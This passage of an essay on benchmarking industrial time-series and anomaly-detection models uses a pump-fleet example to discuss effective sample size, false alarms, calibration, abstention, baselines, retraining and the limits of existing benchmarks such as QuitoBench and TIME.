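The correlation can be close to 1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so its thousands of questions were equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, too few to separate the three best models. QuitoBench may have a similar problem, because each model's roughly 16 million predictions come from 1,290 series at one company over about three weeks.

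When two models are compared, the correlation that matters is that of the difference between their results. If both models fail on the same pumps, those failures cancel out, and the comparison can be much more precise than either score. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this correlation for neighbouring pairs of language models on a test with 14 subjects. The median was 0.001, which still nearly halved the effective sample size because each subject had so many questions. For one pair, whose difference came mostly from a few subjects, the effective sample size was 1/31 of the number of questions.

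A company can use the bootstrap instead of estimating ρ. It draws 20 pumps at random with replacement, takes all their windows, recalculates the difference between the models, and repeats this thousands of times. Wen and Chen did this with 17,731 windows from 100 simulated aircraft engines. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the same purpose, which adjusts the usual standard error for the similarity of results within each group.

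### What to report

The results should include the clean error, the error in each test cell and under each fault, and the degradation. A few other measures would give the company more information about daily use.

The benchmark should report false alarms per pump-month. The company might sound an alarm only if 18 of the last 24 hourly windows look faulty, and count each unbroken run of mistaken alarms as one false alarm. The 20 new pumps provide 240 pump-months in the second year, so 48 false alarms would be a rate of 0.2 per pump-month, or eight a month for the whole fleet of 40. The benchmark should also report how many real faults the model detected. If the new pumps had 15 faults and the model detected 12, the detection rate would be 80%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The precision of that estimate is limited more by the number of faults than by the amount of data.

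The benchmark should report the error at the worst site as well as the average. The error on the worst single pump is less reliable, because some pump will always do badly by chance. If the true error is 10% on every pump and each pump's estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the worst of 20 pumps will on average appear to have an error of about 15.6%. The average error of the five worst pumps would be more stable, though it would also somewhat overstate the true error.

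**Calibration.** When a model gives a fault a probability of 80%, there should be a fault about 80% of the time. When a model predicts the days until a seal needs replacing, its 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods for producing these ranges on seven engineering datasets, including simulated turbofan engines with a type of fault that was absent from training. On familiar data, the methods based on conformal prediction, which sets the width of a range from past errors, covered at least 94.6% of the true values in every dataset. Under the severe shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave a range. Most of the datasets were not time series, but the failure is probably general, because all these methods learn from data collected before the change.

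A benchmark should always report coverage alongside the width of the ranges. Some methods in that study reached full coverage with ranges twice as wide as the target's full spread, which is too wide to help plan a repair.

**Abstention.** A model could also decline to answer and leave the decision to a technician. The twelfth method in the study did this. Its coverage stayed close to 95% on the cases it answered, but under the severe shift it declined to answer 85% of cases. On a concrete-strength dataset, it answered very few cases and covered only 67% of those. If a pump model answers 15% of windows and is right on 95% of those, the company gets a correct answer for only 14% of all windows, so a benchmark that reported only the 95% would be misleading.

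Each of these figures should be an average over several training runs. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) presents a case study on reducing false alarms in which the model only just met its targets on average, and results varied so much between runs that a single run could have passed or failed by chance.

### A simple baseline and a retrained model

A benchmark needs a simple baseline so that readers can tell whether a complicated model is worth using. Wen and Chen compared MOMENT, a time-series foundation model, with much smaller methods trained on normal data from the same task. On recordings of pump sounds, a classic one-class support vector machine had an AUROC of 69%, against 55% for MOMENT, which is barely better than guessing. On the simulated engines, a small network scored 96%, the older Isolation Forest 95% and MOMENT 73%. MOMENT also took about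 45 times as long per window as the small network. Wen and Chen did not fine-tune MOMENT, though, and fine-tuning might have improved its results considerably.

The benchmark should also include a version of the best model that the company retrains every three months, using only faults that technicians had confirmed by then. The intended use rules out retraining, but this version shows how much accuracy the company gives up by that choice. The results might be:

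| | Always "healthy" | Simple baseline | Archive winner | Archive winner, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on known pumps, first year | 50% | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Error on new pumps, second year | 50% | 18% | 20% | 11% |
| Degradation | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Faults detected, out of 15 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| False alarms per pump-month | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The archive winner is slightly worse than the simple baseline under the conditions the company cares about, although with 20 pumps the two-point difference could be due to chance. Retraining has a much larger effect than the choice between these two models. Only the retrained version detects any faults while staying within the limit of one false alarm every five months, so the company might reconsider its plan to go a year without retraining.

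### What existing designs cover

| Design | Task | Useful for the pumps | Missing for the pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial AI Robustness Card | Any industrial time series | Intended use, split rules, fault scenarios, calibration | Shared data for comparing methods |
| QuitoBench | Forecasting | Equal weight for different types of series | New machines, sensor faults, original timestamps |
| TIME | Forecasting | Fresh data, tasks based on real use | Irregular timing, sensor faults |
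| CERN's test | Classification | Disturbances based on noise and operators' experience | Separate tests for new machines and later periods |

The Robustness Card comes closest to the pump design, but it is a procedure, not a dataset. A company can fill in every field and still test too little. The test scenarios in the card's penicillin fermentation example leave out long periods of fouling, rare mechanical faults and disturbances in the raw material supply. The card lists these omissions, but they include some of the conditions that would most worry plant operators.

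QuitoBench is "regime-balanced", but its regimes are statistical types of series, not operating modes of a machine. Xue and colleagues sorted series into eight types by whether trend, seasonality and predictability were high or low, and chose about 160 series of each type. In GIFT-Eval, half of the series belong to one type. The balance in QuitoBench makes some differences between models easier to see. The forecasting network CrossFormer had the lowest average error, 0.279 against 0.314 for the foundation model Chronos-2, but Chronos-2 was slightly better on all four types with strong seasonality. CrossFormer's lead came from the other four types, including one where its error was 0.180 and Chronos-2's was 0.349.

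However, the general ranking of the models stayed similar when the data were balanced. The ranking on QuitoBench had a correlation of 0.865 with the ranking on a set of older public datasets, in which most series are of one type. This is evidence that an ordinary benchmark can rank forecasting models fairly well, at least when the new data are also clean and regular.

TIME's main contribution is to set how far ahead models forecast by what each application needs. It also found that model rankings changed when scores were averaged over individual variables instead of whole tasks. It warns that a nearly flat forecast can score well on a highly variable series, and gives an example in which a forecast with a favourable error missed the spikes entirely. Nie and colleagues criticise TIME and similar benchmarks for grouping series only by their patterns over time and so not examining problems with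 the target, such as long runs of zeros.

### Objections

Such a benchmark would be expensive. Ten methods with five training runs each and four held-out sites require 200 training runs, before any tuning. The injected faults add little, because they only require testing the same models again. Labels would probably cost more. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check each of the log's 960 pump-months against the repair records, the work takes 240 hours. Windmann and colleagues report that most of the effort in the fermentation example went into organising the data and scenarios, and that producing the results was then fairly simple to automate. A company with a small budget could start with the four test cells, which need only a pump number and a date for each window.

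Companies may also refuse to share their data. Alipay released its data only after removing the meaning of each channel, which makes it hard to study faults. The pump company could instead keep the data and run other people's models on its own computers. But then outsiders couldn't check the labels, and Swelam and colleagues could find the problems in the UCR archive only because its data are public. As a compromise, the company could publish the data from two sites and keep the data from the other two for testing. The published data can leave out names and locations, as long as every window has a code for its pump, site and date.

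If the injected faults are public, developers will train their models on them. The CERN network, for example, improved after training on the same kind of disturbance that the test used. Such training is useful if the disturbance is realistic, but the improvement does not show that the network tolerates other disturbances. SensorFault-Bench reduces this problem by providing separate faults for training. The pump company could also keep some fault types secret and replace them each year, or test on readings that do not exist yet, as *LiveHouse-TS* does for forecasts. The recorded sensor failures are the best safeguard, provided that their labels stay secret.

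Worst-case scores can favour models that perform poorly even on clean data. In the table above, the model that always answers "healthy" has the lowest degradation and no false alarms. On the real freeway data in SensorFault-Bench, a forecast that repeated the previous day also had a degradation of only 1.2, but its clean error was almost three times that of the best model. Degradation is therefore more useful for finding out why a model fails than for choosing one. The company should first exclude models that detect too few faults on clean data, then rank the rest by their actual error under difficult conditions.

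The objection about comparability is harder to answer. The UCR archive lets anyone compare a new method with hundreds of published results, but this depends on everyone using the same data and split. If every company builds its own benchmark, a good result on pumps cannot be compared with one on compressors. Changing the secret faults each year makes even two results on the same pumps hard to compare, though the organisers can reduce this problem by numbering each version of the benchmark and rerunning the old models on each new one. Several companies could also agree on the same test cells, measures and selection rule. Their error rates would still not be comparable, but researchers could check whether the same methods do well on different fleets.
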